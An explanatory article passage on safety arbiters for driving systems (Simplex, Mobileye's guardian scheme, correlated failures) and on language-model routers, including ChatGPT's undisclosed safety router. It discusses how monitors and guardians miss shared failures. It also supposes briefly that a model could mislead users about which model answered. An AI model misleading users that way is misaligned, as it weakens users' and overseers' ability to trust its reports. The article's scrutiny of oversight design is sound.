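The car may combine several of these methods, which protect against different mistakes. If Alpamayo confidently plans to drive through a stop sign, a fixed rule would prevent it, but a switch based only on confidence would not.

### Confident and wrong, unsure and safe

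A Simplex decision module switches when the machine is about to leave its recoverable region, a condition that depends on speeds, distances and brakes. Confidence is an estimate of how reliable a plan is, and it can be high even when the car is about to crash.

Suppose a car is driving at 15 m/s towards a lorry lying on its side. The driving model mistakes the lorry's pale roof for open road and gives its plan a confidence of 98 percent. The evaluator switches to the backup only when confidence is below 90 percent, so the model keeps control. A Simplex module that checks every 0.1 seconds, and assumes braking at 6 m/s² and acceleration of at most 2 m/s², has to switch when the lorry is 20.8 metres away. If the model's confidence falls below 90 percent only when the lorry is 10 metres away, the backup brakes too late and the car hits the lorry at about 10 m/s.

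Suppose the car is moving at 3 m/s behind a double-parked van. The model gives equal probability to waiting and to passing, so neither gets more than 50 percent. Both plans are safe, and the car could stop in about a metre.

| | Overturned lorry | Double-parked van |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 98% | 50% |
| Distance to obstacle | 20.5 m | 8 m |
| Simplex switching distance | 20.8 m | 1.2 m |
| Confidence test | Model keeps driving | Backup takes over |
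| Simplex test | Backup takes over | Model keeps driving |

The two tests give opposite results in both cases. Switching behind the van is harmless, though the car may wait there longer than necessary. With the lorry, only the Simplex test prevents the crash, and only if its monitor detects the lorry.

Confidence can still be useful, because a model's confidence might drop in fog before any sensor has measured a dangerous distance, which would give the car time to slow down. An arbiter could therefore switch when *either* test fails, and Nvidia's diagram is compatible with this. Such an arbiter would be more cautious, but it would also switch more often.

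### How good does the confidence have to be?

To switch on confidence, a system needs a model that gives dangerous plans lower confidence than safe ones. Engineers often ask whether a model's confidence is *calibrated*, meaning that plans with 90 percent confidence turn out to be right 90 percent of the time, but a calibrated model may not meet this need. If 1,000 of every million plans are dangerous, a model that gave every plan 99.9 percent confidence would be perfectly calibrated, even though it gave dangerous plans the same confidence as safe ones.

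The safety benefit of switching depends on how many of the dangerous plans get low confidence. If the evaluator rejects the 10,000 least confident plans and 900 of them are dangerous, the number of dangerous plans that get through falls from 1,000 to 100, and the other 9,100 rejections are unnecessary. To judge the design, an outsider would need to know how many dangerous plans get through and how many rejections are unnecessary on real roads, including in conditions that were rare in training.

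Nvidia's public statements on the subject are general. The Nvidia safety report recommends combining generative AI with "high-quality uncertainty quantification and guardrails" and says the company is exploring the use of learned predictions to judge how risky a perception failure would be. This is a research aim and doesn't show how closely Alpamayo's confidence tracks its errors.

### Checking the plan instead

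An arbiter can also test the plan itself instead of using confidence. *SafetyNet* (2021) paired a learned planner with a rule-based fallback layer, which rejected plans that left the drivable surface, intersected another road user's predicted path or required impossible steering. In simulation, the layer reduced collisions by 95 percent and close calls by 40 percent, but increased overly passive driving by 29.5 percent. Collisions were close to zero regardless of how well developed the learned planner was.

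Waymo's robotaxis also check plans. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard layer that tests every path the learned driver proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. If a path breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop". The article does not explain what the car does after the layer rejects a path.

In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's software chief, Srikanth Thirumalai, says the extra layer is needed because even the best AI models "still hallucinate". But the layer also uses AI, including reinforcement learning. A Simplex argument relies on a decision module simple enough to verify, so Waymo has to support its layer largely with test results. The company's long driving record is evidence for the whole system, but it doesn't show how many crashes the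 layer prevented.

### Voting on a path

Engineers often guard against the failure of any one component by installing three and following the majority. This works for yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is an obstacle ahead, but not for choosing a path. If one planner steers left round a bollard, another steers right and a third brakes, there is no majority, and averaging the first two paths would steer the car into the bollard.

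Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driving systems, has a scheme called Primary/Guardian/Fallback that avoids this problem. The primary system proposes a path, and the guardian judges only whether that path is acceptable. If it is, the car follows it. If it isn't, the car follows the fallback system's path. The scheme therefore turns the choice of path into a yes-or-no question, and it tolerates any single failure:

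| What fails | Guardian's verdict | Path followed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | Reject | Fallback's | Safe |
| Guardian | Wrongly reject | Fallback's | Safe |
| Fallback | Accept | Primary's | Safe |
| Primary and guardian | Wrongly accept | Primary's | Unsafe |
| Primary and fallback | Reject | Fallback's | Unsafe |
| Guardian and fallback | Wrongly reject | Fallback's | Unsafe |

BMW uses a related method. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a design in which each sensor channel separately checks whether the car is breaking a safety constraint. If at least two channels find a violation, the car switches to a safe fallback path. BMW's Personal Pilot L3 uses a slightly more complicated version.

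Nvidia's design is structured like Mobileye's, with Alpamayo as the primary, the evaluator as the guardian and the classical stack as the fallback. The guardian helps only if it can recognize when the primary is wrong. If the evaluator's confidence score comes from Alpamayo, the mistake that produces a bad path may also produce a high score. A single fault would then cause the case in the fourth row of the table. In his description, Huang doesn't say where the score comes from.

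### The arithmetic of redundancy

Part of the case for a second system is the amount of driving needed to test a single one. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) estimates that human drivers cause an injury accident about once in 50,000 hours, and sets a target of one dangerous sensing failure in 10 million hours. At 30 mph, that is 300 million miles (the paper gives 30 billion), which is more than Waymo's whole driverless record. A major software change could also make earlier miles less relevant.

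Two systems seem to make the target much easier. Suppose each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any given hour. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000

The pair beats the target by a factor of ten, and engineers can test each system over tens of thousands of hours instead of tens of millions.

This calculation covers only missed dangers. If the car brakes whenever *either* system detects an obstacle, false alarms add up. Two systems that each produce one false alarm in 10,000 hours together produce one in 5,000. Majority voting among three systems reduces both kinds of error, because two systems have to make the same mistake. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which sets out Mobileye's version of the argument, gives this limit:

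chance of a wrong majority ≤ 3cp²

Here *p* is each system's chance of error, and 3 is the number of possible pairs. The factor *c* is 1 if the systems are independent and higher if they tend to fail together. If *p* is 1 in 10,000 and *c* is 1, the majority is wrong at most once in about 33 million hours.

A low average failure rate may not be enough. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) also requires a system to eliminate unreasonable risks. A car that crashed very rarely, but did so every time it met an overturned lorry, might have an acceptable average failure rate and still pose an unreasonable risk.

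### When both systems miss the same thing

The multiplication fails if one cause can disable both systems. Suppose low sun, or some other shared cause, accounts for a fraction β of each system's failures. The chance that both fail in a given hour is then roughly

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With *p* still at 1 in 10,000, the results are:

| Failures with a shared cause | Average time between joint failures |
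|---|---|
| None | 100 million hours |
| 0.1% | 9.1 million hours |
| 1% | 990,000 hours |
| 10% | 100,000 hours |

If even one failure in a thousand is shared, the pair misses the target of 10 million hours. If 1 percent are shared, the systems fail together about 100 times as often as the simple multiplication implies, so *c* is about 100. Testing the systems separately can't measure how often they fail together. Engineers would have to run them on the same roads at the same time and count joint failures, and directly confirming a rate of one in 100 million hours would take at least that much driving. Engineers therefore still face a difficult testing problem, because they have to establish whether the failures are independent.

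*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that shared causes of failure can undermine a safety argument for a monitored system. Examples include reliance on the same GPS signal and different sensors that perform poorly in the same situations. *The Safety Shell* (2023) compared several designs in tests that included faults affecting two channels at once. A third channel, even with limited abilities, clearly helped the car keep driving.

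Mobileye tries to keep its two driving systems from failing for the same reason by giving them different sensors. *True Redundancy* describes one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The production design combines the two systems. Glare that blinds the cameras should leave the other system working, though very heavy rain might impair both.

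The CLA has ten cameras, five radars and 12 ultrasonic sensors. Nvidia's diagram shows a single source of sensor data for a car with both kinds of driving system. If Alpamayo and the classical stack use the same cameras, dirt on a lens could mislead them both. They may also share a processor. Huang referred to two Orin processors, but RoboHorizon reports that everything runs on one, and the computing power Mercedes-Benz lists matches a single Orin.

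Two systems that share no sensors can still make the same mistakes if they were trained on the same data. According to Nvidia's safety report, conventional driving software also uses neural networks for perception. If engineers train those networks and an end-to-end model on the same recordings, and the recordings contain no overturned lorries, both systems may mistake one for open road. Nvidia's two very different planners protect against planning mistakes but not against this shared perception error.

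Waymo's check may have a similar weakness. The forum post *AI driver learns in simulated environments* quotes Waymo's own description, which says that one component of its AI model generates both the car's paths and signals for validating them. If the validation layer relied only on those signals, it would also miss any object the model failed to detect. Waymo calls the layer independent, so it may have other inputs.

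Shared failures are also hard for an overseer to find. Engineers can record every case in which Alpamayo and the classical stack propose different paths, and study the cases where the evaluator chose badly. But when both systems overlook the same lorry, they propose the same path, so the failure doesn't appear in a log of disagreements.

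## Routers in language models: a trained gate between experts and between models

A router is a trained component that chooses which part of a language model system processes an input. Some routers work inside a single model and choose among small networks, called experts, for each token (a word or part of a word). Others, in chat services, choose which model answers a user's message.

### How a mixture of experts works

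Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers as a list of numbers, and most layers contain a feedforward network that transforms the list. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, a router and several feedforward networks, the experts, take the place of that single network. For each token, each of these layers works as follows:

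1. The router gives every expert a score, by multiplying the token's numbers by a row of learned numbers for that expert and adding up the results.
2. It converts the scores into weights that add up to one.
3. The model runs only the *k* experts with the highest scores.
4. It multiplies each of their outputs by the expert's weight and adds them together.

As a formula, the layer's output is

y = Σ pᵢMᵢ(x), summed over the *k* experts with the highest scores

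with weights

pᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)

Here *x* is the token's list of numbers, Mᵢ(x) is the output of expert *i*, and sᵢ is its score.

Suppose a layer has four experts and runs two of them. Each output is a long list of numbers, so the table shows only the number at one position in the list.

| Expert | Score | Weight | Output | Weight × output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.64 | 3 | 1.93 |
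| B | 1 | 0.24 | −1 | −0.24 |
| C | 0 | 0.09 | not computed | |
| D | −1 | 0.03 | not computed | |
| Sum | | | | 1.69 |

Some models rescale the weights of the chosen experts to add up to one, which would give A 0.73 and B 0.27. Either way, the router selects experts and blends their outputs. Skipping C and D saves computing time but leaves no record of what they would have contributed.

Training a router can go wrong in a self-reinforcing way. An expert that does slightly better at first receives more tokens, so it gets more practice and improves further, while the others barely learn. Developers therefore usually add a *load-balancing* term to the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. A common version is

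α × n × Σ fᵢPᵢ

where *n* is the number of experts, fᵢ the share of the work that went to expert *i*, Pᵢ the average weight the router gave it, and α a small constant such as 0.01. If four experts share the work evenly, every *f* and *P* is 0.25, and the term equals α. If one expert does all the work with an average weight of 0.7, the term is 2.8α. Training then lowers the router's weights for the busy expert. If α is too large, the router sends tokens to less suitable experts just to keep the work even.

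In an ordinary mixture of experts, the router and all the experts train together on one objective, usually predicting the next token, so the experts don't have separate goals, unlike the delivery robot's speed and people modules. Joint training also corrects mismatched units. If one expert's outputs are too large, the model's predictions get worse, and training adjusts either the outputs or the weights.

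### FlexOlmo: experts that trained apart

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the Allen Institute for AI whose experts were trained separately. It is designed for organizations, such as hospitals and banks, that can't share their data but might contribute an expert trained on it.

Every data owner starts with the same public 7-billion-parameter model. The owner makes two copies of the model's feedforward networks, freezes one as the "public expert", and trains the other on private data, keeping the rest of the model frozen. Since every new expert learns to work alongside the same public expert, experts from different owners should also work alongside each other.

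The owners build the router without joint training. Each new expert needs one row of numbers in the router. The expert's owner runs a sample of documents through an existing embedding model and averages the resulting vectors to get the first version of the row. The owner then refines the row while training the expert, keeping the public expert's row fixed. When the experts are combined, their rows are stacked into one table.

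This procedure compares each new expert with the public one but never with the other new experts. A news expert might therefore score too highly on mathematical text that a maths expert would handle better. To reduce this problem, Shi and colleagues add a negative number to each new expert's score. Suppose the public expert scores 1.0 on a token, the maths expert 1.4 and the news expert 1.2. An adjustment of −0.3 lowers the maths expert's score to 1.1, which is still above the public expert's, and the news expert's to 0.9, which is below it.

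The researchers first tested a version with four experts (public, maths, educational text and code) on 24 tasks:

| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Best single specialist (maths) | 42.5 |
| Separate models, one chosen per question | 40.0 to 40.8 |
| Separate models, predictions averaged | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo, no extra router training | 46.7 |
| FlexOlmo, with extra router training | 47.8 |
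| Ordinary mixture of experts, same training compute | 46.3 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts, double the compute | 51.5 |

The extra router training used public documents that resembled the private ones. Training the experts to work with the public expert mattered most. Without it, the average fell to 38.8, while removing only the negative adjustment lowered the average by about one point.

A larger version with eight experts, four of them active for each token, averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model. This is a gain of 24 percent, though the paper's abstract gives the average improvement as 41 percent. The combined model scored lower than the maths specialist on maths (48.5 against 53.1) and lower than the code specialist on code (17.2 against 21.0).

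An owner can withdraw by having the expert and its router row deleted, with no retraining. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news and changed little on unrelated tasks. Deletion removes the influence of the owner's data completely if no other part of the model learned from it. The optional router training weakens this argument slightly because it adjusts all the rows together, using public documents picked by a classifier that learned from the private data.

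FlexOlmo's experts are closer to separately optimized modules than ordinary experts are, but their goals don't conflict as speed and safety can, because they all learned to predict text, each from a different collection. The frozen public expert also gives their scores a common reference point, which the rabbit's two modules lacked.

### What experts specialize in

Routing in FlexOlmo mostly follows subject matter. Mathematical text tends to activate the maths expert, though the public expert is also often active and the mix varies from layer to layer. The designers created this division by training each expert on its own kind of text.

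Experts that train together divide the work differently. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), which covers a wide range of models, finds that they carry out narrow linguistic and semantic tasks rather than specializing in broad subjects or simply processing particular tokens. The paper also finds experts easier to interpret than ordinary feedforward networks, especially in models that activate a smaller fraction of their experts for each token.

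An expert's task can be narrow. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) describes an experimental model with 256 experts. One expert in its second layer responded most to words such as "tropical", "storm" and "cyclone", and another to superlatives such as "best" and "largest". The first layer dealt with spelling and word fragments, and the fourth with tense and abstract distinctions of meaning. The model's router was designed to make experts easier to interpret, but a standard router trained the same way produced groupings of similar quality.

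*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) cites growing evidence from other studies that experts specialize by function or meaning, starting early in training. Experts specialize more when developers balance the load across a large, mixed batch of text, probably because a small batch may contain only computer code, and balancing the load within it forces the router to spread code across all the experts.

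The evidence is mixed. The review cites a 2026 study in which Wang and colleagues claim that mixtures of experts scatter knowledge even more than ordinary models do, and other work showing that abilities arise from many experts acting together across layers. But Fayyaz and colleagues found that switching off individual experts could reliably change a model's behaviour.

Overseers could record every choice a router makes, but the record would be hard to use. A model with 32 layers and four active experts per layer makes 128 selections for each token, or about 90,000 for an answer of 700 tokens. Even a correct label for each expert would reveal little about whether the answer was honest, since an expert that specializes in superlatives can contribute equally to true and false statements.

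### GPT-5's router

Choosing between whole models involves far fewer decisions, but each one matters more. Shi and colleagues also tested this approach, using a language model to classify each question and send it to one specialist. With the same specialists, the routed system scored 41.5 on maths with one classifier and 21.5 with another, while the maths specialist alone scored 50.4.

OpenAI put a router of this kind into ChatGPT in August 2025. The *GPT-5 system card* describes GPT-5 as a system with a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them. The choice depends on the conversation's type and complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Smaller versions of both models take over when a user reaches a usage limit.

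GPT-5's router keeps learning after release from signals that include how often users switch models themselves, which responses they prefer, and measured correctness. Like Arbi-Q, it therefore uses its own reward to learn which module to select. User preference and correctness can conflict, for example when users prefer a quick, agreeable answer from the fast model to a slower, more accurate one from the reasoning model. OpenAI has not published how it weighs the signals, and *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* lists the router's architecture among the details the company did not disclose.

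The router uses the conversation to choose a model before either model has answered. It therefore can't assess the system's confidence in a finished answer, as an evaluator in a car might do with a planned path. If the router underestimates a question's difficulty, the user gets only the fast model's answer and can't compare it with one from the reasoning model.

Latent Space reports asking two senior people at OpenAI before the launch whether GPT-5 would have a router and getting inconclusive answers. The system card later confirmed that it did. Many users assumed that GPT-5 was a single model, according to Fortune (2025), and many critics blamed the router for its disappointing performance. Within days, OpenAI let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking". The Decoder reported that they could also see which model had written an answer by hovering over the "Regenerate" button.

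### Overriding the user's choice

The August router chose a model for users who had not picked one themselves. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (OpenAI, September 2, 2025) announced that the next router would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model even if the user had selected a different model. OpenAI explained that reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently in its tests.

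Many users seem to have learned of the change only when they noticed it while using ChatGPT. The critic lex-au, in the self-published *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, dates the discovery to September 27. That day, an investigation posted on X used technical data from ChatGPT to show that the service was passing messages to an undocumented model called "gpt-5-chat-safety". The Decoder confirmed that ChatGPT did not notify users when it switched models.

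Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded the next day in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). He said that OpenAI was testing a safety routing system for "sensitive and emotional topics". He added that the system worked message by message, that any switch between models was temporary, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

Subscribers objected that they were paying for a particular model and could not turn the routing off. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one complaining of "silent overrides" and calling the model menu "basically UI theater". A thread on OpenAI's forum, *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025), quotes a help page about a "Used GPT-5" label, so at least some switches were visible by then. One participant rejected the official explanation and alleged that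 the real purpose was to save computing resources, a claim outsiders cannot check.

False alarms probably account for some of the anger. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.01 percent of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and acknowledges that detecting such rare cases requires tolerating some false positives. False alarms can far outnumber real cases, as with the F-16's needless recoveries. If a detector caught 90 percent of these messages and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the rest, only about one in twelve rerouted messages would show those signs. An unnecessary change of model is much less dangerous than an unnecessary pull-up, but a user writing a sad story may still find it insulting.

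There was also a good argument for rerouting, because the model that answers can make a large difference to a person in crisis. In OpenAI's automated test on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, 92 percent of the updated GPT-5's responses were rated compliant with the company's guidelines, compared with 27 percent for the August version. On conversations about emotional reliance, the figures were 97 and 50 percent. OpenAI wrote both the guidelines and the test, but human experts also judged the updated model better than the older GPT-4o.

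On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, its fast model, and began sending these conversations to it instead of to a reasoning model, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*. OpenAI said that Instant now handled them equally well and answered sooner.

Anthropic has also combined a safety classifier with a change of model, but the user is aware of the interruption and decides whether to continue, whereas ChatGPT's safety router switched models on its own. According to Anthropic's September 2025 announcement of Claude Sonnet 4.5, classifiers look for content related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and can interrupt a conversation. Because they sometimes flag harmless content, users could continue an interrupted conversation with the older Sonnet 4, which Anthropic considered less risky.

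### Routing in late 2026

OpenAI has since returned most of the choice between quick and slow answers to users. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* show that in December 2025 the company stopped automatically switching users on the free and cheapest paid plans to a reasoning model, though they could still select one themselves. In March 2026, OpenAI made automatic switching an option in a settings menu for other paying users, according to Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026).

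OpenAI had promised in the system card to merge the two kinds of model, and by August 2026 it had done so for Plus and Pro subscribers. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that one model now gave them both instant and more considered answers, with a slider to set how much it thought. Free users got a smaller model and a "Think" button. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* criticized the company for leaving free users without its best reasoning models. OpenAI replied that the smaller model was still better than the one it replaced.

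What happened to the safety router is less clear. In October 2026, OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* stated that, for Plus and Pro users, asking ChatGPT to "think harder" would no longer change the thinking level, but that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety". The November version omits that sentence and does not say whether the switching has stopped.

ChatGPT still makes some other choices automatically. According to the November version of OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, subscribers to the $200 plan who use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro are moved to an older model. Business users can let ChatGPT decide when to think longer. In Enterprise workspaces, OpenAI has let administrators redirect the automatic router's harder requests to a smaller reasoning model.

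Routing has also spread to agents that work without a user watching each step. *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter* (Sood, 2026) reports that OpenAI's "dots", agents that keep working on tasks between conversations, will choose a model for each task and may use several. A user who reads only the finished result may have no reason to ask which models produced it.

### Testing the parts and testing the whole

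The GPT-5 system card mainly reports separate results for the fast model and the reasoning model. Those scores alone don't determine how well the routed system performs, because that also depends on which questions the router sends to each model.

Suppose a service has a default model that gives a good answer in 27 of 100 difficult conversations, and a safer model that does so in 92. The router sends 80 of the conversations to the safer model and misses 20. If the missed ones are typical, the system should give about 79 good answers:

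0.8 × 92 + 0.2 × 27 = 79

But the missed conversations may not be typical. With the same scores for the two models and the same detection rate for the router, the system could give as few as 72 good answers or as many as 100. It gives 72 if the default model fails in all 20 missed conversations and the safer model's eight failures are all among the other 80. It gives 100 if the default model succeeds in all 20 and those 20 include the eight that the safer model would have failed.

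The low result is a realistic concern because both the router and the default model may find distress harder to detect when a person hints at it instead of stating it. Testers therefore need to run their tests through the complete service and record which model answered each message. The tests also need to be whole conversations, since the router takes context into account.

Outside researchers may find this difficult. They often test models through OpenAI's programming interface, which gave direct access to the GPT-5 reasoning model and bypassed ChatGPT's router. Results from the complete service can also go out of date quickly, because the router continues to learn and OpenAI can change where it sends conversations. The October 2025 change of destination came about a week after users discovered the safety router.

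### Finding out which model answered

A user can check a label or ask ChatGPT which model is active. Asking is less reliable when the router chooses a model for each message. A message from a worried user might go to the safety model, and the follow-up question "Which model are you?" might go back to the default one. The default model could then name itself correctly but mislead the user about which model wrote the earlier answer. A label attached permanently to each answer avoids this problem.

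Labels and usage records can also leave users unsure which model answered and why. In the forum thread *GPT-5.5 thinking silently routed to 5.4 for 8 days*, a subscriber complains that every response came from an older model than the one selected. In *GPT-5.6 Luna appears in my usage statistics*, another reports finding a model in their records that they had never chosen. These are individual, unconfirmed reports, and either could involve routing, a software fault or a reporting error. They show why logs should include the reason for each switch, such as a safety flag, a usage limit or an administrator's setting, as well as the model's name.

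Even a complete log of switches would contain only the answers users received. To find out whether the router chose well, the company would have to run a sample of messages through both models and compare the results. The most informative sample would include messages the router nearly sent to the other model and some it treated as routine, because any request for help it failed to recognize would be among the routine ones.
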